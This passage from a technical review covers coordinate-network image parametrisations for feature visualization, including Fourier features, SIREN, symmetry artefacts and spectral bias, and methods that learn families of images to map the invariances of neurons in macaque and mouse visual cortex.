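Rendering a smooth network at a higher resolution gives clean curves where an enlarged pixel image would have jagged steps, but it gives no further detail about the unit. The excessive smoothness that *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* aims to correct remains at every resolution. If a network can draw very fine waves, a larger picture may also contain new patterns that had no influence on the unit. For example, stripes spaced exactly as far apart as the fitted positions have the same brightness at all of those positions, so they are invisible at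 224 pixels and appear only in a larger rendering. Zooming out has a similar weakness, because the network extrapolates everything beyond the original border.

If the larger image is given to the classifier at full size, its shapes cover about 3.6 times as many pixels in each direction, and a unit tuned to one size may respond less to them. Any activation reported next to an enlarged picture should therefore be measured on the image at the size used for fitting.

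### Blending two pictures

Two fitted networks with the same architecture have weights θ₁ and θ₂, and each weight in θ₁ has a counterpart in θ₂. Drawing the image for (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1 gives a smooth animation from one picture to the other, because small changes to the weights make small changes to the image.

Interpolating between the weights of two coordinate networks differs from fading between their images. Suppose one network draws an edge on the left, the other draws it on the right, and they differ only in the bias that sets the edge's position. Averaging their weights gives one strong edge in the middle, whereas averaging their images gives two faint edges.

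Averaging unrelated weights shrinks them, to about 71 per cent of their typical size at the midpoint, which would tend to make the intermediate pictures plainer. Lucid compensates by multiplying the blended weights by 1 + t(1 − t). At the midpoint this factor is 1.25, which brings the weights back to about 88 per cent of their typical size.

The search raised the units' activations only at the two ends of the animation, so the frames between them may activate neither unit. The route between the ends is also partly arbitrary. Swapping two hidden channels in one network, along with all their connections, leaves its image unchanged but changes how its weights pair with the other network's. The animation can then pass through different shapes between the same two ends. Smooth morphing is therefore not evidence that two units are related.

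### Counting the parameters

The small number of weights partly explains why Lucid's coordinate network produces smooth pictures. The first hidden layer has 72 weights and biases, the other seven have 1,176 each and the output layer has 147, for a total of 8,451. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, almost 18 times as many, so the network can't produce most of the possible images, whatever its activation function.

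The explanation doesn't carry over to the cortical studies. In the two-dimensional, non-periodic version that Baroni and colleagues tested, the network has 20 inputs from the sines and cosines and two latent inputs:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (22 + 1) × 15 | 345 |
| Seven further hidden layers | 7 × (15 + 1) × 15 | 1,680 |
| Output | 15 + 1 | 16 |
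| Total | | 2,041 |

Batch normalisation would normally add another 240 parameters. The images for simulated neurons have 30 × 30 = 900 pixels, less than half the number of parameters in the network. Those for macaque neurons have 93 × 93 = 8,649 pixels, over four times the number of parameters. Bashiri and colleagues use a larger network, with 12,751 or 17,751 parameters, depending on whether the 50 Fourier dimensions they give for each kind of input already include both sines and cosines. Both totals exceed 8,649.

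A shortage of parameters can't by itself explain a bias in a single image from one of these networks. The latent inputs are constant within an image, which leaves 2,011 of the 2,041 parameters to determine 900 pixels. The network generates a whole family of images, however, and the family contains far more pixel values than any one image.

Having more parameters than pixels doesn't guarantee that the network can produce every image either. In the two-pixel example with equal brightnesses, replacing s by s₁ + s₂ + s₃ gives three parameters for two pixels, but the two pixels are still always equal.

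Ha's default settings multiply the coordinates by 10 before the first layer. This adds no parameters and doesn't change which images the network can produce, since dividing the weights on those coordinates by 10 would undo it. But with starting weights of the same size, the scaling makes the patterns much finer.

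## Setting the fineness and regularity of the patterns

The fineness of the patterns depends largely on the network's input frequencies and activation functions. These choices can also make a picture symmetrical, repetitive or centred.

### Coarse patterns first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest.

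They also moved the weights of a trained network in random directions and found that this degraded the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fine detail requires many weights to work together precisely. Blending the weights of two networks, as Lucid does for its animations, is therefore likely to destroy fine detail before coarse shapes.

The tangent kernel accounts for the order. As in the two-pixel example, each pattern develops at a speed set by its strength in the kernel, called its eigenvalue. In an ordinary coordinate network, the eigenvalues fall rapidly as the frequency rises, so the finest patterns hardly develop at all (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020, *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*).

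For shallow and very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that learning a wave of frequency k takes time proportional to k². If this held for a coordinate network that needs 10 steps to draw one cycle across the image, the network would need 1,000 steps to draw ten cycles and 25,000 to draw fifty. A search of 512 steps would reach about seven cycles.

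Much of the evidence, including the experiments that *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) cites, comes from ReLU networks, whereas Lucid uses the arctangent. But *Implicit Neural Representations* (Jayasundara and Patel, 2026), a signal-processing review of coordinate networks, describes the same preference in networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. Both are S-shaped curves like the arctangent, so Lucid's network probably behaves the same way.

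### Waves as inputs

Tancik and colleagues' remedy is to replace the position p = (x, y) with a list of waves, called Fourier features, before it enters the network:

γ(p) = [cos(2πb₁·p), sin(2πb₁·p), …, cos(2πbₘ·p), sin(2πbₘ·p)]

Each b is a pair of numbers that sets the direction and fineness of one wave. These pairs were drawn at random and kept fixed, so the network only had to learn how to combine the waves. The standard deviation σ of the random numbers mattered much more than the shape of their distribution.

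A larger σ raises the eigenvalues of fine patterns. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) shows that with a small σ, only the lowest frequencies have eigenvalues noticeably above zero, and training learns only those. That calculation assumes infinite width, but it agreed well with ten random networks of width 1,024. Lucid's layers have 24 channels, so the theory is less accurate for them.

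Fourier features also make the kernel of a wide network the same everywhere on the canvas, so that it depends only on the distance and direction between two pixels. With raw coordinates, the kernel also depends on where the pixels are. In the network without hidden layers, for example, a push on a corner pixel moves that pixel by 7, but the same push on the centre pixel moves it by only 1.

Tancik and colleagues tested the method by sampling a random one-dimensional signal at 32 points and fitting it with a ReLU network of four layers and 1,024 channels. When the fast input waves were weak, the network learned the low frequencies but almost never the high ones. With stronger fast waves, it learned both. But the error at positions between the 32 points was smallest at an intermediate setting, because very strong fast waves let the network fit the points and still get the signal wrong between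 them. Such errors are one possible source of the new patterns in enlarged visualizations.

### How many cycles fit across the image

A value of σ is hard to interpret without the formula and the coordinate range. Suppose the first layer computes sin(bx), x runs from −1 to 1, and b is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. Across the image, bx changes by 2b, and a full cycle takes 2π, so the image contains b/π cycles. With b = 1 this is about 0.32 cycles, which looks like a gradual change from dark to light. Almost all draws of b lie between −3 and 3, which gives less than one cycle. An image with about 3.2 cycles would need b = 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean and practically never occurs.

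Suppose a unit responds best to a grating with ten cycles across the image, which requires b ≈ 31. If the unit's gradient is a grating of that kind, very little of it reaches the weights, because the wave sin(x), even when scaled to fit as closely as possible, accounts for only about half a per cent of the energy of the grating sin(31.4x).

Later layers can make finer waves. For example, sin(31 sin x) has roughly the right spacing in the middle of the image, although its stripes are almost twice as wide at the left and right borders. But a weight of 31 is far from typical starting values. With Lucid's 512 steps and a learning rate of 0.005, Adam moves a single weight by about 2.6 at most. Several layers can share the increase, but the gradients have to lead the optimizer to those weights.

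It is more likely to settle on a broad band or an edge that excites the unit weakly, since a sharp edge contains a little of every frequency. Someone looking at the picture could then conclude that the unit detects edges. If a search over pixels reached a much higher activation, that would be a warning against this conclusion. Bashiri and colleagues' stopping rule, which compares the two activations, would never be met in this case.

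Papers differ in whether they put 2π inside the sine. Tancik and colleagues do, and let each coordinate run from 0 to 1, so b is simply the number of cycles. The number of cycles for b = 10 varies more than twentyfold between conventions:

| Coordinate range | sin(bx) | sin(2πbx) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.6 | 10 |
| −1 to 1 | 3.2 | 20 |
| −√3 to √3 | 5.5 | 34.6 |

An image 64 pixels wide can show at most 32 cycles, so the last of these would be too fine for it. Anyone copying σ from a paper should check the range in the code as well as the formula.

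### Sines in every layer

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, left the coordinates alone and used a sine as the activation function of every hidden layer:

hₖ₊₁ = sin(Wₖhₖ + bₖ)

They called the design SIREN. Its first layer also multiplies the weighted coordinates by ω₀ = 30. With no factor of 2π and coordinates running from −1 to 1, a first-layer weight of 1 gives about 9.5 cycles across the image. Training can change these frequencies, whereas Tancik and colleagues' frequencies stay fixed.

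Sitzmann and colleagues draw the starting weights of each layer after the first uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the layer's number of inputs. This gives the input of each sine a standard deviation of about 1. Networks with less carefully chosen starting weights trained slowly and fitted poorly.

In one experiment, several networks were fitted to a photograph. The SIREN reproduced it accurately, and so did a ReLU network with sines and cosines as inputs, but only the SIREN also reproduced the image's derivatives, which describe how brightness changes from point to point. On a 300-frame video, the SIREN scored close to 30 decibels, about 5 more than the plain ReLU network, so its squared error was roughly a third as large. The photograph comparison is more useful to a designer because it suggests that sine and cosine inputs alone achieve much of the improvement. Jayasundara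 and Patel still find some blur with such inputs in the eye and feathers of a bird in their own test image.

Fine detail may not require a sine. Jayasundara and Patel describe work in which Gaussian activations and several other non-periodic functions also drew fine detail. According to that work, the activation function needs a slope steep enough to separate neighbouring positions and varied enough to let the picture be smooth in one place and sharp in another. Designers can therefore get fine detail without building in repetition, although a Gaussian introduces its own symmetry. Newer activation functions oscillate without repeating exactly. WIRE multiplies a wave by a Gaussian so that it dies away, and FINER uses sin(ω(|x| + 1)x), which oscillates faster as x moves away from zero.

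These studies mostly evaluate a design by how well it reproduces a known signal. Feature visualization has no target image, and a network that can produce any image can also produce the high-frequency noise that results from plain pixel ascent. A researcher who replaces Lucid's network with a SIREN will therefore probably have to turn the random shifts and rotations back on.

The FreSh method chooses ω₀ or σ before training by measuring the frequencies in the output of untrained networks and picking the setting whose frequencies best match the target's. This matching is impossible without a target, but rendering the output of a few untrained networks is still useful for seeing how fine their patterns are. In Lucid, this requires random output weights, because Lucid's own starting image is flat grey.

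### Waves as outputs

In *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez put the waves at the other end of the network. Instead of a colour, the network returns a 10 × 10 grid of wave strengths F for each colour channel at every pixel. The colour is then the real part of

I(x, y) = (1/10) Σ F[ωₓ, ω_y] e^(i2π(ωₓx + ω_y y)/10)

where the sum runs over whole numbers ωₓ and ω_y from 0 to 9, and x and y count pixels. An ordinary coordinate network corresponds to a 1 × 1 grid with a single constant "wave". Since F itself changes smoothly from pixel to pixel, the picture can have regions of fine texture that shade gradually into one another.

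The Fourier-CPPN and Lucid's network each reconstructed photographs of textures, and the match was judged by the activations inside VGG-19. The average error was 1.07 × 10⁵ for the Fourier-CPPN and 1.6 × 10⁵ for Lucid's network, which smeared tiger fur and lost part of a honeycomb. But the Fourier-CPPN must output at least 300 numbers per pixel instead of 3, which raises the total number of weights and biases from 8,451 to at least 23,000. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the waves from the effect of the extra weights.

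Both networks did worse when the task was to invent a new texture with the same statistics as a given one. Lucid's network left large areas of plain or slowly changing colour. The Fourier-CPPN filled such areas with a texture that repeats every 10 pixels, which is what constant wave strengths produce. Tesfaldet and colleagues noticed the tiling in one corner of a picture of pebbles. In a feature visualization, such tiling could easily be mistaken for a repeated motif that the unit detects.

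### Mirrors, repeats and centred layouts

The absolute value and the square produce mirror symmetry just as Stanley's Gaussians do, because each has the same value at u and −u. If a network receives |x| and y but not x, the left and right halves of every picture are mirror images. Any change to one pixel then changes its mirror image by the same amount, so the visualization of a unit that responds to a single eye on the left would show two eyes. If the network also receives x, it can produce asymmetrical pictures, though it still tends toward symmetry.

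A Gaussian of w₁x + w₂y + b is symmetric about the line where that sum is zero, and so is the squared arctangent in Lucid. This mirror line can lie anywhere. But the 24 channels of Lucid's first layer have 24 different lines, and the unsquared arctangents aren't symmetric, so the whole picture usually isn't symmetric either.

Biases affect the layout too. Tesfaldet and colleagues start them at zero, so all 24 lines pass through the centre of the canvas until the search moves them. In a network without biases, the lines always pass through the centre. If such a network uses ReLU, doubling both coordinates doubles the output, so brightness along each ray from the centre can change only in proportion to distance. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* proves a related result, that two-layer networks without biases can't represent odd frequencies.

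Later layers preserve the repetition of a sine wave. Jayasundara and Patel explain that passing a wave through a nonlinear function adds waves with two, three or more times its frequency. For example, squaring sin(ωx) gives a wave of frequency 2ω. These harmonics supply fine detail but repeat whenever the original wave does. If every input wave has four cycles across the image, the picture repeats four times, regardless of what the unit responds to. Waves with randomly drawn frequencies rarely share such a period.

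Some designs use a regular series of frequencies along the horizontal and vertical axes only. Jayasundara and Patel warn that this favours patterns aligned with the axes. A diagonal wave is still possible, because

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

but the hidden layers have to construct the products. For a unit that responds to oriented stripes, this could make upright stripes appear sooner than diagonal ones for no reason to do with the unit.

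Giving the network each pixel's distance from the centre, or radius, as an input makes centred layouts easy. The networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* receive x, y and 1.4√(x² + y²). A pattern computed from the radius alone consists of concentric rings, and a Gaussian of the radius is a spot in the middle. The radius input is awkward for a neuron that responds to a small region away from the centre, because the rings surround the middle of the canvas rather than that region.

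### The same picture from different networks

The architecture does not determine how a network will use its symmetric functions. In the same paper, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley studied images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred CPPN pictures by choosing parents from the 15 shown in each generation. One of the bred images was a skull. The researchers kept the architecture of the skull network, including its mixture of activation functions, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its image looked identical to the original.

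Kumar and his co-authors drew the output of every hidden neuron as an image to see how each network built its skull. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the network used mostly the same calculations for both halves of the skull. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network altered the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole picture. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. Training with only ReLU activations gave the same result.

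They analysed only three images in depth: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. All three came from Picbreeder, so evolution had already found a tidy network for each. They chose which weight changes to display, though they also published the full set. They don't blame gradient descent as such, since networks that evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image in earlier work also became bloated. They think it may matter more that nobody on Picbreeder was aiming for a skull. Symmetry appeared first, and later pictures built on it.

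Feature visualization normally uses gradient ascent on a fixed objective, so its coordinate networks probably resemble the trained skull network more than the evolved one. A Gaussian in the architecture lets a network use symmetry, but the search may still encode the two halves separately. The effect on the finished image is harder to predict, because the skull experiment prescribed the colour of every pixel, while the objective of activating a unit leaves much of the image unspecified. Two search methods might well fill in those unspecified parts differently.

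Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, give more direct evidence that the effect of a design choice depends on the search. They evolved coordinate networks to match five target images, with and without Fourier features and with and without gradient descent on the weights. They scored the results by perceptual similarity, for which higher is better, and averaged over 40 runs:

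| | Raw coordinates only | Fourier features added |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Evolution with gradient descent | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Fourier features helped only when the search used gradients. Dean and Cheney attribute this to the extra inputs adding more weights than random mutations can tune. Experience with evolved CPPN images is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same inputs in a gradient search.

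### Design choices and their signs

The signs in this table are reasons to suspect the parametrisation, but a unit can also respond to any of these patterns.

| Design choice | Structure imposed | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates, smooth activation functions | Coarse patterns develop long before fine ones | Broad, soft shapes with little texture |
| Fourier features with small σ | Only slow waves develop readily | Ramps and bands as wide as the canvas |
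| Fourier features with large σ | Fine waves develop quickly | Dense texture or noise; new detail on enlargement |
| Input frequencies along the axes only | Horizontal and vertical waves are easier than diagonal ones | Upright stripes and grids |
| Input waves with a common period | Exact repetition | The same motif at equal distances |
| Sine in every layer | Harmonics of the first layer's waves | Ripples and fine, regular texture |
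| 10 × 10 waves at the output | Texture repeats where the wave strengths are constant | Tiles 10 pixels wide |
| Gaussian, absolute value or square | Symmetry about one or more lines | Mirrored pairs, ridges and bands |
| Radius input | Pixels at the same distance from the centre share a value | Rings or a central spot |
| Biases absent or starting at zero | First-layer lines pass through the centre | Edges or rays that meet in the middle |
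| Gradient search with a fixed objective | Separate calculations for similar parts | Often none, until changing a weight distorts the whole picture |

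## Learning a continuous family of exciting images

Each search described so far produces one image, which can't show what changes a unit tolerates. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, include simple and complex cells. A simple cell responds to a small patch of stripes with a particular orientation, width and phase (the position of the light and dark stripes within the patch). A complex cell responds to the same patch at any phase. Optimising an image for either cell produces a Gabor, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, so the image doesn't show whether the cell tolerates changes in phase.

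To see that property, researchers need the invariance manifold, the continuous set of different images that all excite the unit almost maximally.

### Several images at once

Repeating the search from other random starting points can fail to reveal the range of images that excite a unit, as Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) show in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. They simulated a complex cell that slightly prefers one phase but responds at more than 80 per cent of its maximum to all the others. Four of six searches ended at the preferred phase.

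They therefore optimised the six images together and rewarded them for being different:

Σ a(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The minimum runs over all pairs of images, and d is the distance between two images' representations in the preceding layer of the network. A further term favours images that have high probability under a model of natural photographs. The value of λ was the largest that kept the average activation above 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated cell, or above 90 per cent for units in image classifiers. With this λ, the six images for the complex cell had evenly spaced phases.

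Using the smallest distance instead of the average affects whether the images spread out. Suppose the six images each have a norm of 1 and form two groups of three identical images, half a cycle apart. The average squared distance between pairs is 2.4, the same as for six evenly spaced phases, so maximizing the average would not favor filling the gaps. The smallest distance is 0 for the two groups and 1 for the even spacing.

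In an early layer of the classifier VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues could at least double the smallest distance for every unit, and increase it a hundredfold for some, while losing no more than 10 per cent of the activation. Units in a network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the tolerance comes from training. Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture at any position, while others responded to a shape in a particular place, even if it bent or shifted locally. ResNet-50, a different classifier trained on the same photographs, had far fewer texture units.

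This method produces a handful of separate images but gives no way to move from one to the next without losing the unit's response.

### The circle of phases

A standard model of the complex cell uses two Gabors with the same orientation and stripe width, a quarter of a cycle apart. One, g_even, is symmetric about its centre and the other, g_odd, is antisymmetric. The cell adds the squares of their matches with the image:

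a(x) = (g_even · x)² + (g_odd · x)²

Let both Gabors have a norm of 1 and be orthogonal to each other. A Gabor of any phase φ is then a mixture of the two,

x(φ) = cos φ · g_even + sin φ · g_odd

and its activation is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. As φ goes from 0° to 360°, the images trace a circle in the space of all possible images, and the cell responds equally strongly all the way round.

A straight line between two of these images leaves the circle. The image half a cycle away from x(φ) is its negative, with light and dark exchanged, so the midpoint between the two is blank, as Baroni and colleagues point out. For two phases a quarter of a cycle apart, the midpoint excites the cell half as strongly as either image does.

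Raising the contrast of the midpoint solves this for phase, except when the midpoint is blank, because the average of two Gabors that differ only in phase is a fainter Gabor at the phase between them. It doesn't solve it for orientation, because the average of a vertical and a horizontal Gabor is a plaid, not a diagonal Gabor. If the two Gabors barely overlap, a neuron that takes the strongest response among simple cells of many orientations would respond to the full-contrast plaid at only about 71 per cent of its maximum. For such neurons, the search has to find a curved path.

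### One network for the whole family

Baroni and colleagues find the path by giving their coordinate network a latent variable z along with each pixel's position. The network uses the same weights to produce a different image, I(z), for each value of z.

At each training step, the program lays out a grid of evenly spaced values of z and draws an image for each. It shifts the grid by a random amount, up to half a grid step in either direction, so that the network also trains on the values in between. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average over the grid of

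L(zᵢ) = a(I(zᵢ)) / a_MEI + c log(Nearᵢ / Farᵢ)

The first part, the activation term, divides the neuron's response to I(zᵢ) by a_MEI, its response to the most exciting image (MEI) from an ordinary pixel search. A value of about 1 means that I(zᵢ) excites the neuron about as strongly as the MEI does.

The second part, the contrastive term, rewards resemblance between neighbouring images and difference between distant ones. Nearᵢ is the average of exp(s/τ) over images whose latent values lie close to zᵢ, and Farᵢ is the same average over all the others. The cosine similarity of two images, s, is 1 for identical images, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for an image and its negative. In these experiments, neighbours were the grid points within 10 per cent of the grid's length in each direction. Rewarding resemblance between neighbours makes the picture change gradually as z increases, whereas the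 images could appear in any order along z if the objective rewarded only difference.

The temperature τ determines how much the most similar images dominate Farᵢ. An identical image contributes almost 800 times as much as an opposite one when τ = 0.3, but only 1.22 times as much when τ = 10. The term therefore depends mainly on average similarity at high temperatures, while at low temperatures it mainly penalises the most similar images, much as Cadena's minimum distance does.

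The logarithm cannot exceed 2/τ, so Baroni and colleagues set c = c̄τ/2, which limits the contrastive term to c̄ at any temperature. They reduced c̄ during training, for example from 2 to 0.5. A strong contrastive term at the start seemed to separate different invariances and prevent sudden jumps, but it also made the images less exciting.

The researcher also chooses the topology of the latent space, meaning how its ends connect. If z enters the network as a plain number, the space is a line. If it enters as cos z and sin z, z = 0 and z = 2π give the same input, so the space is a closed loop. Two latent variables give a flat sheet, or a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if both are periodic.

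### Why a line stops halfway round

For the complex cell, the similarity of two images depends only on the difference between their phases:

x(φ) · x(φ′) = cos φ cos φ′ + sin φ sin φ′ = cos(φ − φ′)

On a line, the first and last values of z are as far apart as possible, so the contrastive term rewards making their images different. The table shows the effect of spreading evenly spaced images over more of the circle.

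| Part of the circle covered | Similarity of the two ends | Average similarity of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.81 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.41 |
| 270° | 0 | 0.09 |
| 360° | 1 | 0 |

The images at the two ends of the line differ most when it spans 180°. Beyond that they become more alike, and at 360° they would be identical. The term penalises this similarity because the latent values of the two images are far apart, and Baroni and colleagues give this as the reason a line doesn't complete the circle. On a closed loop the ends are neighbours, so the term rewards their similarity and the circle can close.

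The ends can't be the whole explanation, because the average similarity of evenly spaced images keeps falling until the circle is complete. But if the images cluster towards the two ends of a half circle, their average similarity also approaches 0 while the ends remain opposite.

The line stopped at 180° of phase at every temperature tried. For a neuron that responds to an odd Gabor at any orientation, the line covered slightly more than half the rotation at high temperatures and almost all of it at low ones. Baroni and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the images are to one another. At most angles, a rotated Gabor has little in common with the original, so the two ends of the line produce similar images only when it covers almost the full rotation. At low temperatures, weaker similarities have little effect.

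### Neurons with known invariances

Baroni and colleagues built simulated neurons out of Gabors so that they knew the correct answer in advance. With one periodic latent variable, the network recovered the full circle almost perfectly, both for the complex cell and for the orientation-invariant neuron. The results with two latent variables were as follows:

| Simulated neuron | True invariance | Sheet-shaped latent space | Torus-shaped latent space |
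|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | None | One image | One image |
| Complex cell | All phases | Half the phases; one variable unused | All phases; one variable unused |
| Phase- and orientation-invariant | All phases and orientations | Half of each range | Both ranges, on separate axes |
| Phase-invariant, with 90° of orientation | All phases, part of the orientations | Half the phases, all 90° of orientation | Orientations covered twice, or sudden jumps |

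The last case is difficult for a torus because each latent variable must return to its starting point, while the neuron's range of orientations has two ends. The network either goes through the range and back or jumps from one end to the other. A researcher who didn't know the true invariance could mistake the jump for a property of the neuron, or mistake the half circle of phases on a sheet for a limit on the phases the neuron responds to. Running both topologies takes little extra compute and helps guard against these mistakes.

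Too high a temperature can make the method miss an entire invariance. For the neuron that accepts every phase and orientation, a torus-shaped latent space found both invariances at τ = 0.3 but only phase at τ = 10, leaving one latent variable unused. At high temperature, the contrastive term depends mainly on the average similarity between images. This average equals the squared norm of the mean image, so it can't fall below 0, and a full circle of phases already brings it to 0. Adding orientation can't lower it further, though it does remove images that look alike despite being far apart in the latent space. With c̄ = 1, replacing a circle of phases with completely unrelated images would raise the contrastive term by about 0.28 at τ = 0.3 but only about 0.01 at τ = 10. The activation term doesn't favour either family, because the neuron responds equally to both.

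The weight c̄ determines whether a simple cell's family collapses to one image. Suppose all the images differ from the best one by a small angle θ, in different directions. The response of a simple cell then drops by about θ²/2, while the contrastive term rises by at most about c̄θ²/2. With c̄ = 0.5, the final value in these tests, the drop is at least about twice the rise, so the family collapses. A real neuron whose response fell only half as fast as a simple cell's would be on the borderline. The researcher's choice of c̄ therefore partly determines what counts as an invariance.

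A latent space with too few dimensions finds only part of the manifold. With one periodic variable, the network learned a closed loop through the phases and orientations that excite the neuron, and different random starts gave different loops. All the images on these loops were highly exciting, so the activation did not reveal that part of the manifold was missing. The network also approximated invariances with gaps in them, so a smooth family of images is not evidence that the neuron's own invariance is continuous.

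Baroni and colleagues then used a response model of 458 macaque V1 neurons and selected cells that scored as complex on a separate index. The network found almost exact phase invariance in these cells. The method can therefore recover a known invariance from a model fitted to noisy recordings, but this result is a weaker test of whether it can discover an unknown one.

### Comparing neurons by aligning their families

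Two neurons may tolerate the same changes but respond most strongly to different parts of the visual field, or to different sizes and orientations. Comparing their images directly would then make the neurons look unrelated. Bashiri and colleagues solve this by moving one neuron's family of images onto the other neuron.

They give the network that generates the family of images fewer but wider layers. They also encode the latent variable z as sines and cosines of several frequencies, like the pixel coordinates, so that small changes in z can produce more complicated changes in the image. Finally, they compute the contrastive term only where the neuron's MEI has strong contrast, which removes the reward for varying pixels that don't affect the neuron's response.

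For macaque neurons, the stopping rule accepts a family of images whose responses average at least 90 per cent of the MEI's response, with none below 85 per cent. This allows some variation even when a neuron has no invariance. For example, a simple cell that sums weighted pixels still gives 85 per cent of its best response when the phase is 32° off, so a family spanning about 60° of phase would pass.

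After learning the family, they freeze the network's weights and learn an affine transformation of the coordinates, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear the images. They first centre the images on the second neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to, and scale them to match its size. They then try different rotations and improve the transformation by gradient ascent on the second neuron's average response. A coordinate network suits this well because it can draw the image directly at the transformed positions, without interpolating between pixels.

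They express the result as a relative activation, (α − α₀)/(α_MEI − α₀), where α is the second neuron's average response to the borrowed family after alignment, α₀ is its response to a grey image, and α_MEI is its response to its own MEI. A value of 1 means the borrowed family excites the neuron as much, on average, as its own MEI does.

The comparison is asymmetric. A simple cell's single Gabor fully excites a suitable complex cell, but the complex cell's family contains Gabors of every phase, most of which excite the simple cell weakly or not at all. If an idealised simple cell's response is cos φ when positive and 0 otherwise, its average response over all phases is 1/π, or about 32 per cent of its maximum. Bashiri's team tabulates the relative activation for every ordered pair of neurons and groups neurons with similar rows.

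They tested the method on 36 simulated neurons, six each of six types: even simple cells, odd simple cells, complex cells and three types with more complicated invariances. Neurons of the same type differed in position, orientation, scale and shear. The clustering recovered all six types.

In a separate simulation of 40 simple cells, two earlier methods that compare neurons by their response-model weights separated the cells by size, and one also separated them by orientation. Alignment grouped the cells as even or odd. Images that excited one type still excited the other fairly strongly, because an odd Gabor shifted sideways resembles an even one. The grouping therefore depends on a modest difference in response.

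### Five clusters in macaque V1

Bashiri and colleagues applied the method to the 100 of 458 neurons whose responses their model predicted best. They found five clusters containing more than one neuron. The two largest corresponded to simple and complex cells, while neurons in the three smaller ones preferred more complicated patterns. For example, neurons in one of the smaller clusters responded to checkerboard-like textures, even when the textures changed locally.

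The number of clusters, five, depends partly on human judgement. Hierarchical clustering gives a tree, and someone must decide where to cut it. The team looked at the images and chose the cut that gave the fewest clusters while the neurons within each still appeared to share an invariance. The resemblance within a cluster therefore results partly from this choice. The cluster sizes do not show how common each type is in V1, because the 100 neurons were not a random sample.

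To test whether the clusters were stable, they repeated the procedure with five random seeds and obtained an adjusted Rand index of 0.75. This index measures how far two clusterings agree on which pairs of neurons belong together. It is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. The clusters are fairly stable, but some neurons are grouped with different neurons from run to run.

They also checked whether the families were specific to one response model. They trained a second model on the same neurons, with a different final stage and without one type of internal block, and showed it the families made with the first model. On average, these excited the corresponding neurons 89 per cent as strongly as families made with the second model itself. If the second model's own families stopped near the 90 per cent threshold, the first model's families reached roughly 80 per cent of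 the response to a pixel-optimised image.

This check changed the response model but not the method of drawing the images. If the coordinate network tends to add a certain pattern, it will add it to both sets of families, and the 89 per cent figure won't reveal it. The checkerboard cluster needs particular care because the hidden layers can readily multiply two waves, which produces a checkerboard. The team already had a pixel-optimised image for every neuron, so checking those for checkerboards would be an easy first step.

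The clusters might also result from recording artefacts or from spike sorting, the step that assigns electrical signals to individual neurons. Bashiri and colleagues say they can't fully exclude this and would need to show the images to the animals to confirm the clusters. They note in the clusters' favour that each contained neurons from both monkeys. They also list three other limitations: the number of alignments grows with the square of the number of neurons (100 neurons need 9,900), an alignment can get stuck in a poor position, and one latent variable may be too few for other areas of the cortex.

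Cadena and colleagues, however, had found only simple and complex cells when they applied their six-image method to a response model of monkey V1. They inferred that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two teams used different response models and generated the images differently.

### A check with a second parametrisation

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, varied the parametrisation. They recorded from mouse V1, trained a response model and optimised the pixels of 20 images per neuron. Their objective, which followed Cadena's, maximised the smallest distance between images while keeping each predicted response above 85 per cent of the response to the MEI.

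For many neurons, the images varied in only one part of the receptive field. That part could contain different crops of a particular texture, while the rest had to contain a fixed pattern. The team named this bipartite invariance. It would be hard to guess from a single image, which shows one crop of the texture next to the fixed pattern but doesn't show that only one of them can change.

For 97 neurons, they made the images again with a coordinate network like Bashiri's, using one or two latent variables. Each neuron's new images resembled its own pixel-based images more than those of other neurons, and they were about as diverse. This supports the claim that the variation comes from the neurons. But the test is not very demanding, because the images could still match by neuron even if the coordinate network added the same pattern to all of them. The two searches also used the same response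 model and both blurred the gradient, so they shared some biases.

The team got stronger evidence by showing the pixel-based images to living mice and recording from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the MEI, less than the 85 per cent the model predicted.

They also showed control images that were closer to the MEI, measured by pixel differences, than any of the varied images. Randomly altered MEIs produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and patches of natural photographs produced 63 per cent. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of large change to the MEI, but respond less strongly after some smaller changes.

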